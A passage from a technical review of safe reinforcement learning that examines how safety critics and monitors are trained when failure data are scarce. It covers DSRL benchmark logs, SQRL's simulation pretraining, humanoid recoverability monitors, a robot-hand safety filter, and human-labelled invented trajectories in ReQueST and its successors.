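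They used data from DSRL, a public benchmark introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). For each of six tasks, they marked 50 trajectories chosen at random from the 30% with the highest cost. The unlabelled set contained every trajectory with more than 50% of the reward, including the marked ones. In the circle task, it held 673 trajectories. The table gives the true average cost per trajectory, which was not available to the algorithm. The last column is from the appendices to *OSIL*, which compare each trajectory's learned cost with its true cost.

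| Task | Cost, marked set | Cost, unlabelled set | Learned cost matches true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 616 | 125 | yes |
| Ant, speed limit | 460 | 122 | yes |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 155 | 110 | partly |
| Point robot, circle | 248 | 130 | yes |
| Point robot, goal | 84 | 39 | partly |
| Point robot, button | 169 | 85 | partly |

Burnwal and colleagues report that, on average across the six tasks, their method did nearly 2.8 times as well as the best earlier one. Its safety was close to that of a reference algorithm trained on the same trajectories with the true costs and rewards. However, that reference algorithm exceeded the cost limit in Liu and colleagues' own tests, where its cost averaged 1.68 times the limit on the button task and 1.12 times on the goal task.

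In the circle task, the method's performance fell gradually as the number of trajectories marked as bad shrank from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, though it stayed ahead of the other methods. Burnwal and colleagues attribute the decline to coverage, since five trajectories show fewer kinds of bad behavior than 50. The method still beat the alternatives when 20% of the marked trajectories were replaced by ordinary ones, but its performance fell as that share rose.

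Learning from a marked set of trajectories failed when the set mixed dangerous behavior with poor performance. In one experiment, the 50 marked trajectories included some that were dangerous and others that only earned little reward, such as those of a robot that stood still or wandered off. None of the algorithms tested learned a safe policy in either of the two tasks. A task can be done badly in many ways, so the low-reward trajectories left little room for dangerous ones in such a small set. Bad examples collected for a safety critic should therefore exclude trajectories that are only incompetent.

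*SafeMIL* (2025) uses the same two kinds of data. It rejects one remedy for the shortage of examples, adding noise to a learned policy to generate trajectories of graded quality, because this would require running the noisy policy in the environment.

### One label for a whole trajectory

A person may know that a drive was unsafe but not when it became unsafe. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) trains on trajectories that are each labeled only as safe or unsafe, and infers which steps were responsible. In its tests, the hidden rule is that a trajectory is unsafe if it breaks the constraint more than 25 times.

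The model estimates the probability that the trajectory has been safe up to each step, and scores each step by dividing the new probability by the previous one. Suppose the estimates for five steps are 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.19 and 0.19. The scores are then 1, 0.95, 1, 0.2 and 1, so the fourth step gets most of the blame. Multiplying the scores gives the final estimate, 0.19, so the model can learn all of them from the one label at the end of the trajectory. No score can exceed 1, so a trajectory can't become safe again after a mistake. The model also keeps a summary of the trajectory so far, because a violation that is harmless as the third is decisive as the twenty-sixth.

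The learned blame was low in stretches without violations and highest in the five steps just after the count reached 25. These steps are close to where the label changed, but the mistake that a driver could still have corrected came earlier. A safety critic therefore has to pass the blame back from these steps to that mistake, as it does from any recorded violation.

Low and Kumar pretrained the model on DSRL trajectories until it classified about 95% of them correctly. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the trajectories were unsafe. They then used the model to train policies online on 12 simulated tasks, labelling more trajectories during training. Average cost stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks. A standard algorithm that saw the true cost at every step exceeded 25 on five of them, though it usually earned more reward. The method used between about 2,600 and 8,800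 labelled trajectories per task. A script wrote the labels, and labelling that many by hand would be a lot of work. The policies also kept failing in the simulator during training, so the log supplied only part of the unsafe experience.

### Why benchmark logs contain so many failures

Burnwal and colleagues took all their data from DSRL, and Low and Kumar pretrained on it. DSRL has more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, covering simple robots, walking robots with speed limits and self-driving cars. Its logs contain many failures. The number of trajectories that count as unsafe depends on the cost limit. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard limits for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks as 20, 40 and 80 per episode. In five of the six tasks in the table above, the average unlabelled trajectory exceeds even the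 loosest limit.

The share of unsafe steps is high too. An episode in the three speed-limit tasks lasts at most 1,000 steps and each violating step costs 1, so at least 11% to 12% of the steps in those unlabelled sets are violations. Yang and colleagues' baseline, trained in the same family of simulators, had less than 1% in its buffer late in training. The comparison is inexact because Burnwal and colleagues kept only high-reward trajectories, which favours fast robots that break the speed limit. But the whole dataset also seems to contain a high share of unsafe steps. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate every trajectory, its cost averaged 2.3 times the limit on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 3.35 times on a second set of simulated robots.

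The logs contain many failures because of how they were built. The policies that generated them were trained with several algorithms under different cost limits, some of them loose, and could fail any number of times without damage because they ran in a simulator. Trajectories with similar total cost and reward were then thinned out to keep the data diverse. Suppose 900 of 1,000 trajectories are safe and nearly identical, and the other 100 are unsafe in various ways. Removing 800 of the safe ones raises the unsafe share from 10% to 50%. A company's log of normal operation resembles the data before thinning, probably with far fewer than 100 failures.

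Some algorithms also assume that the log contains unsafe trajectories. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines its problem as learning from a log that contains both safe and unsafe trajectories. *OASIS* (2024) generates safer or more rewarding data, as specified, from a driving log that already contains trajectories of varied safety. A good score on such data doesn't show that a method would work on a log with only three crashes.

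Critics were also unreliable when the logs contained plenty of failures. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the three algorithms that rely on learned critics averaged between 2.1 and 3.2 times the cost limit on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One of them reached 12.5 times the limit on a button task, yet was so cautious in the driving simulator that it earned almost no reward. A policy that imitated only the safe trajectories, without a critic, averaged 0.6 times the limit on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks but earned less reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the swings between risk and excessive caution to inaccurate estimates of future cost.

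DSRL includes tools for making its logs harder to learn from. One filter deletes trajectories within a chosen range of cost and reward, which could imitate a log from a very cautious policy. Liu and colleagues discuss experiments with two other filters, one that reduces the total amount of data and one that relabels some dangerous trajectories as safe. Most algorithms became less safe with less data, but that filter removes both failures and successes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having few failures. Liu and colleagues also ask other researchers to contribute real-world data. Xue and colleagues, who object that the usual methods depend on abundant unsafe samples, ran their tests on Safety-Gymnasium logs with few or no violations.

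## Failing first in simulation

DSRL's logs contain so many failures because a simulated crash does no harm. An engineer can also let the agent fail in a simulator, train the safety critic on those failures, and then use the critic to restrain the agent while it learns a task in which failure matters.

Srinivasan and colleagues described an early version of this approach in 2020, called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). In the first phase, pretraining, the agent practises an easier version of a task and is free to fail. In the second, fine-tuning, it starts from the pretrained policy and learns the harder target task while the critic rejects risky actions. The same states count as unsafe in both phases. Pretraining could also use a slow-moving robot, a robot with a person standing by, or records of past car accidents, but all of their experiments, including the target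 tasks, ran in simulation.

### Careful steps followed by reckless ones

The task policy trains with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as progress on the task, so the agent tries many things, some of them unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that training the safety critic on all of the agent's past experience would make it too pessimistic, because that experience comes from both good and bad policies. A cautious step near an edge may be harmless, but if an untrained policy took that step and then walked off the edge, the data make the step look dangerous.

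Suppose half the records of a careful step come from an early policy that fell on its next move 60% of the time, and half from a later policy that fell 2% of the time. Overall, 31% of these steps led to a fall two steps later. With SQRL's default discount of 0.7, the average value is 0.31 × 0.7², or about 0.15, which is above the default threshold of 0.1, so the critic blocks the step. For the later policy alone, the value is about 0.01.

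The dilemma is that the critic needs varied data with many unsafe situations, but the behaviour after each action should resemble that of the careful agent that will use the critic. SQRL's answer is to train the critic on data from a policy that the critic already constrains. Pretraining repeats three steps:

1. The task policy acts without any restraint. The program stores these transitions in a large buffer and uses them to train the task policy.
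2. The same policy runs several episodes in which it may take only actions that the critic rates below the threshold. These episodes go into a second, smaller buffer.
3. The program updates the safety critic on the second buffer.

After a careful step in the second buffer, the agent usually goes on being careful, so the step gets a fair value. However, the critic never trains on the failures from step 1, which are probably the most numerous. The second buffer also contains fewer violations as the critic improves, a cycle that Yang and colleagues later called the safety paradox.

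The implementation departs from this plan by drawing the next action from the unconstrained policy when it computes the critic's bootstrapped target. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that they did this because the critic was too pessimistic early in training and rejected most safe actions. But the critic then estimates the risk of an agent that acts without constraints after the current step, which will usually be higher than the risk of the agent in use. This probably brings back some of the pessimism they wanted to remove.

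The change also weakens the argument for excluding old data. If the program draws the next action from the current policy, the reckless actions the early policy took later do not affect the target. Even so, they found that a small buffer of recent episodes seemed to give better estimates.

### Actions just below the threshold

A constrained policy could stay so far from danger that the critic learns nothing about the boundary. To counter this, SQRL looks for actions during pretraining whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and the candidates have estimated risks of 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.30, it picks the one at 0.09.

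If the critic's risk estimate is right, the agent usually avoids a violation, and the buffer gains a near miss. If the true risk is much higher, the agent soon fails, and the buffer gains a violation where the critic underestimated the risk. Recovery RL's navigation demonstrations contain few near misses of this kind.

The rule directly corrects underestimates of risk but not overestimates. If an action has a true risk of 0.01 but the critic estimates it at 0.30, the agent cannot take the action and so collects no evidence that it is safe. The estimate can improve only through similar actions that the agent does take. The rule also requires the critic to be roughly right already, since an estimate of 0.09 from an untrained network does not show that an action is near the constraint boundary.

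With SQRL's default settings, the critic blocks an action that makes a violation certain six steps later but not one that does so seven steps later. An engineer has to choose the threshold and the discount during pretraining, because testing values on the target task would be unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues report no run without the sampling rule, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

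### Lava, a running robot and a cube

The first task is the one from the first section with two lava pits. The agent's movements are noisy, and the direct route to the goal is a narrow bridge between the pits. Every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, falling in about 1% of the time.

The second task uses a simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. It learned to run at 0.3 metres per second in pretraining and at 0.4 in fine-tuning. With SQRL it fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning. With soft actor-critic and no safety critic, it fell about three times as often, although it had gone through the same two phases. In a variant of the task, the speed stayed the same and the friction under the robot's feet rose by 25%.

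The third task is to turn a cube in a simulated five-fingered hand without dropping it. In pretraining, the policy learned quarter turns in four directions, and in fine-tuning it had to turn the cube an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the unconstrained algorithm was better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues attributed this to an overly cautious policy.

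The four earlier safe methods compared with SQRL had the same pretraining and fine-tuning, so SQRL's advantage doesn't come from extra practice.

A 5% fall rate still means many falls. Fine-tuning lasted 500,000 steps and a Minitaur episode lasts at most 500, so there were at least 1,000 episodes. If the 5% is a share of episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times while learning to run slightly faster. That is far fewer than 150 falls, but more than most owners of a physical robot would accept.

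The number of failures during pretraining is harder to establish. Srinivasan and colleagues plot the failure rate over time but give no total in the text or tables. The lengths of pretraining and of an episode give only the smallest possible number of attempts:

| Task | Pretraining steps | Longest episode | Fewest possible episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava bridge | 50,000 | 30 steps | about 1,670 |
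| Minitaur | 500,000 | 500 steps | 1,000 |
| Cube | 1,000,000 | 100 steps | 10,000 |

If, for illustration, one episode in ten ended in failure, SQRL's pretraining would have involved at least 167 falls into lava, 100 falls by the robot and 1,000 dropped cubes. Without the real figures, we cannot compare the number of failures SQRL needs with that of Recovery RL, which needed only about 1,000 staged transitions in one task, or judge whether pretraining on a physical robot would be practical.

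### What the guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning has a discounted probability of failure below the threshold ε. The argument is short. The constrained policy never takes an action with a value of ε or more. Its overall risk is the average value of the actions it does take, so that must be below ε too. The proof rests on four assumptions, which they apply to the analysis and not to the experiments:

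1. The critic is exact for every state and action that the agent experienced in pretraining.
2. An action's chance of leading to a given unsafe state is either zero or greater than ε.
3. The pretraining data cover every state and action that the agent meets in fine-tuning.
4. In every state that is not itself unsafe, some action has a chance of leading to another such state.

The third assumption removes the problem that the method is supposed to solve. Fine-tuning is meant to teach something new, and a robot that has only run at 0.3 metres per second may have no record of a stumble at 0.4. Outside its training data, the critic's output is a guess, as at the end of the four-state chain in the first section. The published listing of the fine-tuning algorithm has no step that updates the critic, so fine-tuning would not correct these guesses. Srinivasan and colleagues name queries outside the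 training data as a subject for future work.

Even full coverage would not be enough if the physics changed, because the critic's value is defined by the dynamics of the pretraining environment. When the friction under Minitaur's feet rises by 25%, the same action in the same state can have a different result, so a critic that was exact before can be wrong. None of the four assumptions requires the two environments to have the same dynamics.

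The proof requires every state that the agent enters to have an action with a value below the threshold, but the fourth assumption doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that in some state every action has a 50% chance of causing a collision at the next step. The state satisfies the assumption, because half the time the agent moves to another safe state. But with a discount of 0.7, every action has a value of at least 0.35, so the critic rejects them all.

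The second assumption excludes small risks that add up. Suppose a robot has a 4.7% chance of falling at every step, whatever it does. With a discount of 0.7, its value is about 0.099, just below the threshold, yet it would fall after about 21 steps on average and would almost certainly not finish a 500-step episode. Small risks are bound to occur with noise like that in the lava task, because the chance of a fall changes gradually with distance from the edge. The low failure rates in the three experiments are therefore better evidence for SQRL than the theorem is.

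### Simulators have gaps in coverage too

An agent that can fail safely in simulation still may not visit the states it needs to learn from. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier methods for assuming that training data will naturally cover the boundary between states a robot can recover from and states it can't. They train a monitor in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The monitor, which is closely related to a safety critic, estimates whether a particular balancing policy could bring the robot back to a steady standing position within three seconds.

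Feng and colleagues explain that a simulator cannot cover a walking robot's states by placing the robot directly in each one. A small error in the pose can push a foot through the floor, and the simulator then computes meaningless forces. The robot has to reach each state by moving there or by being pushed.

So they train a second policy to find the missing states. It starts from states already in the data and is rewarded for reaching ones where the monitor's estimate is uncertain, while avoiding ones that the monitor rates as unrecoverable with high confidence. The balancing policy then tries to recover from each new state, and the program records the outcome. The explorer resembles the policy that Yang and colleagues train to violate on purpose, but it is rewarded for reaching uncertain states rather than for failing. Any state that is still uncertain at the end counts as unrecoverable.

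Their tests on a simulated car that drives at a fixed speed and can only steer show how much the explorer's abilities matter. Coverage here is the share of truly recoverable states that the monitor recognises with low uncertainty.

| How the program explored | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Random steering | 27% |
| Random steering with a constant lean to one side | 41% |
| Trained explorer | 66% |
| Trained explorer that can also slide the car sideways | 92% |

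For the humanoid, the explorer could adjust the hip joints and push the torso with up to 50 newtons. Feng and colleagues tested the monitor on states produced by stronger pushes, of 100 newtons for one second. After 30 rounds of exploration, the share of recoverable states it classified correctly rose from 67% to 89%, and for the hardest group of pushes from 43% to 87%. These gains mostly reflect fewer needless alarms. The monitor also missed some dangerous states, as about 6% of those it classified as recoverable were not.

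Feng and colleagues also found that bootstrapping alone worked poorly for training a monitor when data were incomplete. In a simpler test system, about 12% of the states that such a monitor rated recoverable were actually unrecoverable. Adding the outcomes of complete simulated runs to the training reduced this to about 6%. They attribute the difference to optimistic estimates in regions without data.

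In simulated walking with the strongest pushes, switching to the balancing policy whenever the monitor raised an alarm cut falls from 12.2% to 8.9%. For a walking policy with badly degraded sensors, falls dropped from 47.8% to 20.8%. The test on the physical G1 was a demonstration that reported no counts. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) also trained a monitor in simulation and then ran it on a real robot. That monitor predicts whether a humanoid can carry out an emergency stop without falling.

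### A real hand protected by simulated drops

The best count of real failures comes from *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), which uses a task much like SQRL's cube task. Chuang, Shah and colleagues trained a 16-joint robot hand in simulation to move an object to a series of positions and orientations without dropping it. They then trained a safety filter on top of the finished policy, also in simulation, and ran both on the physical hand without further training.

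The filter is a network that adds a correction to every action, rather than a critic with a threshold. At each step until the object falls, it earns a reward of up to 1, with less for larger corrections, so it learns to change the policy's actions only as much as needed to keep the object in the hand. Without simulated drops, making no correction would always earn the most. Thousands of parallel simulations with random friction, masses, pushes and hand orientations supplied these drops, and training the filter took about two and a half hours.

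The physical hand attempted 4,800 goals in 13.3 hours. One version of the system received the object's position from motion-capture cameras around the workspace, and the other had only a depth camera on the wrist. The table shows the number of drops in 300 attempts for each object and setting.

| Object | Motion capture, no filter | Motion capture, filter | Wrist camera, no filter | Wrist camera, filter |
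|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rubber duck | 7 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Knife | 4 | 1 | 22 | 4 |
| Wineglass | 3 | 1 | 51 | 40 |
| Total of 1,200 | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |

With motion capture, the filter cut drops by three quarters, and the hand still reached 91.5% of its goals, compared with 95.2% without the filter. With the wrist camera, most of the remaining drops involved the wineglass. Chuang and colleagues replayed the recorded images and found that the system occasionally misjudged the positions of the real knife and wineglass badly, which hardly ever happened in simulation. They suggest these errors may explain the poor results. The filter also relied on the wrist camera, and its simulated training had included few errors of that size.

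Chuang and colleagues also compared the filter with learned safety critics, but only in simulation and only on the rubber duck. A critic that handed control to a fallback policy when it predicted a violation reduced drops from 9.1% to 8.2% of goals, but the share of goals reached fell from 92% to 79%. A gentler method, which moved each action only as far towards the fallback as the critic required, reduced drops to 4.8% but reached 82% of goals. The correction network had 4.5% drops and reached 91%. They observed that an object in an apparently firm grip could slip after a barely visible change in finger movement. A critic has to predict the slip before it can intervene, which may be why the critics did worse.

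The filter was less useful in situations unlike those it had trained on. In further tasks, the hand had to pick up and flip a wineglass, screw in a lightbulb, and set a duck upright. It succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts without the filter and 12 of 25 with it. Chuang and colleagues say the reasons are hard to tell, partly because the arm followed scripted movements that could fail on their own, but these tasks were far outside the filter's training.

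### Realistic failures at unrealistic rates

A simulator can reproduce the right kinds of failure at the wrong frequency. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three robot-arm policies in matched simulated and physical scenes, running each of twelve combinations of policy and conditions 30 times in both settings. Success rates in simulation and reality were closely correlated (r = 0.91), but violation rates were not (r = 0.09). The same mistakes occurred in both settings. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm.

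Thirty runs give only a rough estimate of a violation rate, so chance may explain some of the mismatch, although success rates from the same runs agreed well. There was a similar gap with the duck, which the hand, using motion capture and no filter, dropped in 9.1% of simulated goals and 2.3% of real ones, under slightly different test rules. A safety critic's threshold of 0.1 chosen in a simulator may therefore correspond to a very different risk on the real machine.

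The usual way to prepare for such differences is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training in the hope that the range covers reality. *SPiDR* (2025) reports that this often fails to satisfy safety constraints in practice. It links unsafe transfer to cases where the randomised simulators predict different next states, and adds a penalty for that difference to the cost. A critic trained on the adjusted cost would rate an action as riskier where the predictions differ, even if no simulator shows a violation.

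Fixing differences in appearance between simulation and the real world may require real data. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a system for robot arms with two learned parts, a detector that recognises developing hazards in camera images and a policy that decides when the robot should go back to an earlier safe position. The policy moved from simulation to the physical robot unchanged, because it receives only a summary of the risk, not the images. The detector needed further training on labelled real images. Hazards fell by about 78% on average across three physical tasks, with 25 runs of each.

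## Imagined unsafe situations labelled by a person

The simulators in the previous section had physics written by an engineer and a rule that marked unsafe states, but some tasks have neither. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that writes an embarrassing email to its user's boss. A rule that detects such an email would be hard to write, but most people would recognise one on reading it. A person can judge an invented email just as well, so nobody has to send one first.

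*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, whose baselines appeared in the first section, presents a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). ReQueST uses a dynamics model to invent situations, including dangerous ones, and asks a person to label them. The agent starts work in the real environment only after the person is satisfied with what the system has learned.

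### Choosing what to ask

ReQueST has five steps:

1. The program obtains a dynamics model, usually by training it on transitions recorded beforehand, from random actions or safe expert demonstrations. A second model generates plausible starting states.
2. The program invents a trajectory by running a sequence of actions through the dynamics model. It scores the trajectory by one of the four criteria below, calculates how small changes to the actions would raise the score, and adjusts them repeatedly.
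3. The person labels each transition in the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and each label stands for a reward.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.
5. The agent acts by planning. It simulates possible action sequences with the dynamics model and picks one with a high predicted reward.

A random invented trajectory would usually be uninformative, so each criterion looks for a different kind of useful question:

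- **Uncertainty.** The program looks for behaviour on which the networks disagree. If they put the chance that a state is unsafe at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a label settles more than it would if all three said 0.01.
- **High predicted reward.** This finds behaviour that the networks rate highly by mistake, which an agent would otherwise exploit.
- **Low predicted reward.** This adds behaviour that is probably unsafe.
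- **Novelty.** The program looks for unfamiliar trajectories, whatever their predicted reward.

Leike and Reddy compare the criteria in Car Racing, a video game in which the car must stay off the grass. With fully trained networks, the car drives onto the grass as fast as possible in the low-reward search and follows the road round a bend in the high-reward search. In the uncertainty search, it drives to the edge of the road and slows down, which is the sort of near miss that a safety critic needs. In the novelty search, it stands still.

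The low-reward search finds unsafe states only if the networks can already predict roughly where those states are. Before the first unsafe label, the networks' lowest prediction could be anywhere, so the program has to rely on uncertainty and novelty to find the first unsafe state. A trajectory that scores well may also be impossible, so a penalty keeps the search close to trajectories that are likely under the dynamics model. The best penalty strength and the usefulness of each criterion varied between tasks.

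### Turning the labels into a safety critic

ReQueST learns a reward model, which rates single transitions, but its labels could also train a safety critic. The person's "unsafe" label is the cost c = 1 in the critic's equation, and the invented trajectories are chains of transitions, so a program could train Q_risk on them by bootstrapping, as it would on recorded ones. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) already fits a cost function to an evaluator's labels and reduces the evaluator's work by showing only unfamiliar trajectories, although its experiments simulated the evaluator.

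For *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the lead author labelled recorded robot data by marking the frame where the violation began in each of 1,300 trajectories. This took about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per trajectory. A classifier trained on these labels then identified failure states for a learned safety filter.

Training a critic requires a more accurate dynamics model than training a reward model does. A reward model can learn that touching a wall is bad from an imagined picture of a robot touching one, but a critic can learn where the robot must start braking only if the imagined braking distance is right. If the dynamics model predicts that the wheeled robot from the first section can brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the predicted stopping distance from 2 metres per second is 33 centimetres instead of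 50. The critic would then place the constraint boundary 17 centimetres too close to the wall, even if a person labelled every imagined collision correctly.

### The trap that the baselines never met

In the 2D navigation task, the agent starts training in the lower left corner of a square map, near the goal. A trap lies towards the upper right. In the test, the agent starts in the upper right corner, so it has to get round the trap to reach the goal.

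In the baselines, the user labels what the agent has done in the training environment. An agent that starts near the goal finds it almost at once, so it has little reason to explore further and the user never gets to label the trap. ReQueST generates positions all over the map, including inside the trap, for the user to label. Its reward model classified 100% of the unsafe states correctly, and its agent never crashed in the test, whereas the baselines crashed about 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts and neither crashed nor reached the goal in the rest.

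A program, not a person, supplied the labels in every ReQueST experiment, according to the project's GitHub page. The paper plots its results against the number of queries, but its text gives no total. Its tasks included classifying handwritten digits and Car Racing, where ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700 while the baselines stayed below 1,000.

The trap experiment also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is getting a model trained on safe data to invent an unsafe state. The 2D task used a hard-coded dynamics model, and the trap is a set of positions on the map, so the program could place the agent there without having learned what a trap looks like. The result does show that choosing questions well works better than waiting for the agent to reach danger by chance.

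### Real people and a cliff edge

In a follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested this with people. They built a 3D arena where the agent collects up to three apples and sees only camera images. One version has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. The dynamics model learned from recordings of paid contractors exploring the arena while trying not to fall.

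A contractor watched an invented clip of 50 frames and drew a curve of the reward over time, instead of choosing among three labels. The curve was positive near an apple and negative near the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The next 200 used only two of the four criteria, high and low predicted reward, with 100 clips for each.

| Work | Amount | People | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
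| Exploring the arena | 15,000 trajectories | 20 | 160 |
| First round of curves | 500 clips | 1 | 8 |
| Second round of curves | 200 clips | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary agent that learned by trial and error fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to fall. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all due to contractors' mistakes. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

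The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 curves, and the dynamics model needed 16 times as many hours of work as all the curves together. Invented data can be as unbalanced as real data, however. When Rahtz and colleagues went back to the three simple labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. An engineer who relied on labels of random clips to teach an agent about a rare accident would probably have the same trouble.

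The contractors sometimes fell, so the dynamics model's training data included falls. Rahtz and colleagues therefore deleted every recording that contained an unsafe state, retrained the dynamics model, and had contractors draw new curves on the clips it produced. The agent was about as safe as before. This is the best evidence that the dynamics model can be trained without examples of failure, but the contractors' instructions help to explain the result. The contractors marked the reward as negative *near* the edge, and safe recordings contain many views from there, so the model did not have to generate falls.

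That works only where the approach to danger is visible. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which passes through no nearly unsafe state before it drops the cup. They suggest training the dynamics model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. Distance is also a poor substitute for the constraint boundary when safety depends on speed, as it does for the braking robot.

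The agent avoided falls by planning rather than with a critic. It compared 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, and then planned again. The arena ran at 60 steps per second, so the agent looked less than two seconds ahead. A critic trained on the same labels could in principle predict dangers further ahead.

### Letting the person drive into danger

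Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST's search is slow and keeps the person waiting through a long series of questions. In their method, DROPJ, a user instead plays the game inside the learned model for a few minutes, using the arrow keys, and deliberately drives onto the grass and into other cars. The program then cuts the recordings into short clips and shows them in pairs. The user says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better.

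The answers become a number μ, the target for the model's probability that the first clip is better. With their example weights, μ is 1 if only the first clip is safe and 0.75 if both are safe and the user prefers the first. When the model predicts 0.5, the gap between prediction and target is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the first kind of answer has twice the effect on the model. They present this as a proof that the model will put safety first, but it covers only predictions near 0.5. If both clips are unsafe, μ is 0.5, so the label doesn't show which was worse.

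For training a safety critic, the two safe-or-unsafe answers are more useful than the preference. Each answer labels a whole clip, so a program would still have to identify the step that made a clip unsafe, as Low and Kumar's method does for whole trajectories.

In experiments with real users on Car Racing and a harder version with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that having a person drive significantly reduced the computation needed for training. The users' answers about safety could also make the trained agent safer, though sometimes it performed worse. As with staging failures on a real robot, users will act out only the accidents that come to mind. The approach also abandons the goal of learning from safe data alone, since Kazantzidis and colleagues say that the recordings used to train the model should include past failures or controlled ones, such as a vehicle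 rolling gently into foam barriers.

The method in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also collects preferences over simulated trajectories and selects those whose reward is uncertain, but it takes the more cautious approach of avoiding regions that the recorded data don't cover. The trajectories are therefore more likely to be realistic, but they would seldom include a danger that was missing from the data.

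### Can a person judge an invented scene?

Video models trained on large amounts of web video may have learned about dangers that appear in no robot log. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They edited images of a robot's workspace to add hazards, then used a video model to generate what the robot would do next. In one clip, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. They report examples but no count, so it is unclear how often the video model would generate a failure that the real robot would not repeat.

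The video model also generated impossible events. In one clip, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Reviewers in *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) checked a dataset of generated videos of robots injuring people for such errors and found robot arms floating without support and objects passing through each other. A person may still label the injury in such a clip correctly, but a critic trained on its transitions would learn incorrect physics.

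Realistic clips can be hard to judge too. *SafeStage* (2026) had people label 240 rendered clips of robots as safe or unsafe and compared their labels with those of an automatic checker. The checker's reported precision (95.81%) and recall (98.77%) correspond to nine disagreements. In seven, the checker flagged a violation in a clip that a reviewer had labelled safe. According to the paper, brief contacts and small clearance violations may be hard to see on video, so reviewers probably missed real violations in some of these seven clips.

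People also disagree with each other. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) asked five raters about each generated scenario in one of its test sets and discarded those with little agreement. It kept only videos for which the raters' chosen intervention times had a standard deviation below one second. This filtering is sensible for a test, which needs clear answers, but in training data for a safety critic it would remove many of the most valuable examples, because people are likely to disagree most about situations close to the constraint boundary.

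A person can't watch enough clips to train a large critic, so some projects train a model to imitate the person's verdicts. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes GigaWorld-1, a system in which people rate some generated clips on a four-level scale and a vision-language model rates the rest. The scale combines the robot's success and the video's realism in one number. A safety critic would need separate ratings for the two, since a low combined rating could mean either a dangerous action or an unrealistic video. Other methods have a language model write the cost function instead of relying on a person's labels.

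## Unsafe states generated by a learned model

Xue and colleagues designed their method, PROCO, for logs like the supervised robot's in the first section, where every recorded state has c = 0. The engineer needs a safe log, a written description of the constraint and, if possible, up to 100 unsafe transitions. A language model turns the description into a cost function. A dynamics model trained on the log predicts the results of actions the robot never took, and the cost function identifies the unsafe predictions. The critic trains on these predictions and the log.

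### From a written rule to a cost function

The program trains seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, then keeps the five that predict best on a held-out fifth of the log. These five models form a group called an ensemble.

The language model receives an explanation of each number in the robot's observation, the constraint in plain words, and a request for a Python function that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one. The function should be a little more conservative than the constraint and count near violations as unsafe.

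The program then checks that the function flags all 100 known unsafe transitions and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If the function fails either check, the program sends the result back to the language model, which tries again, up to ten times.

In one task, a robot has to push a box while staying more than 0.3 metres from hazard zones and not touching pillars. The language model needed three attempts:

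| Attempt | Hazard counts as unsafe within | Pillar counts as unsafe within | Share of safe log flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | accepted |

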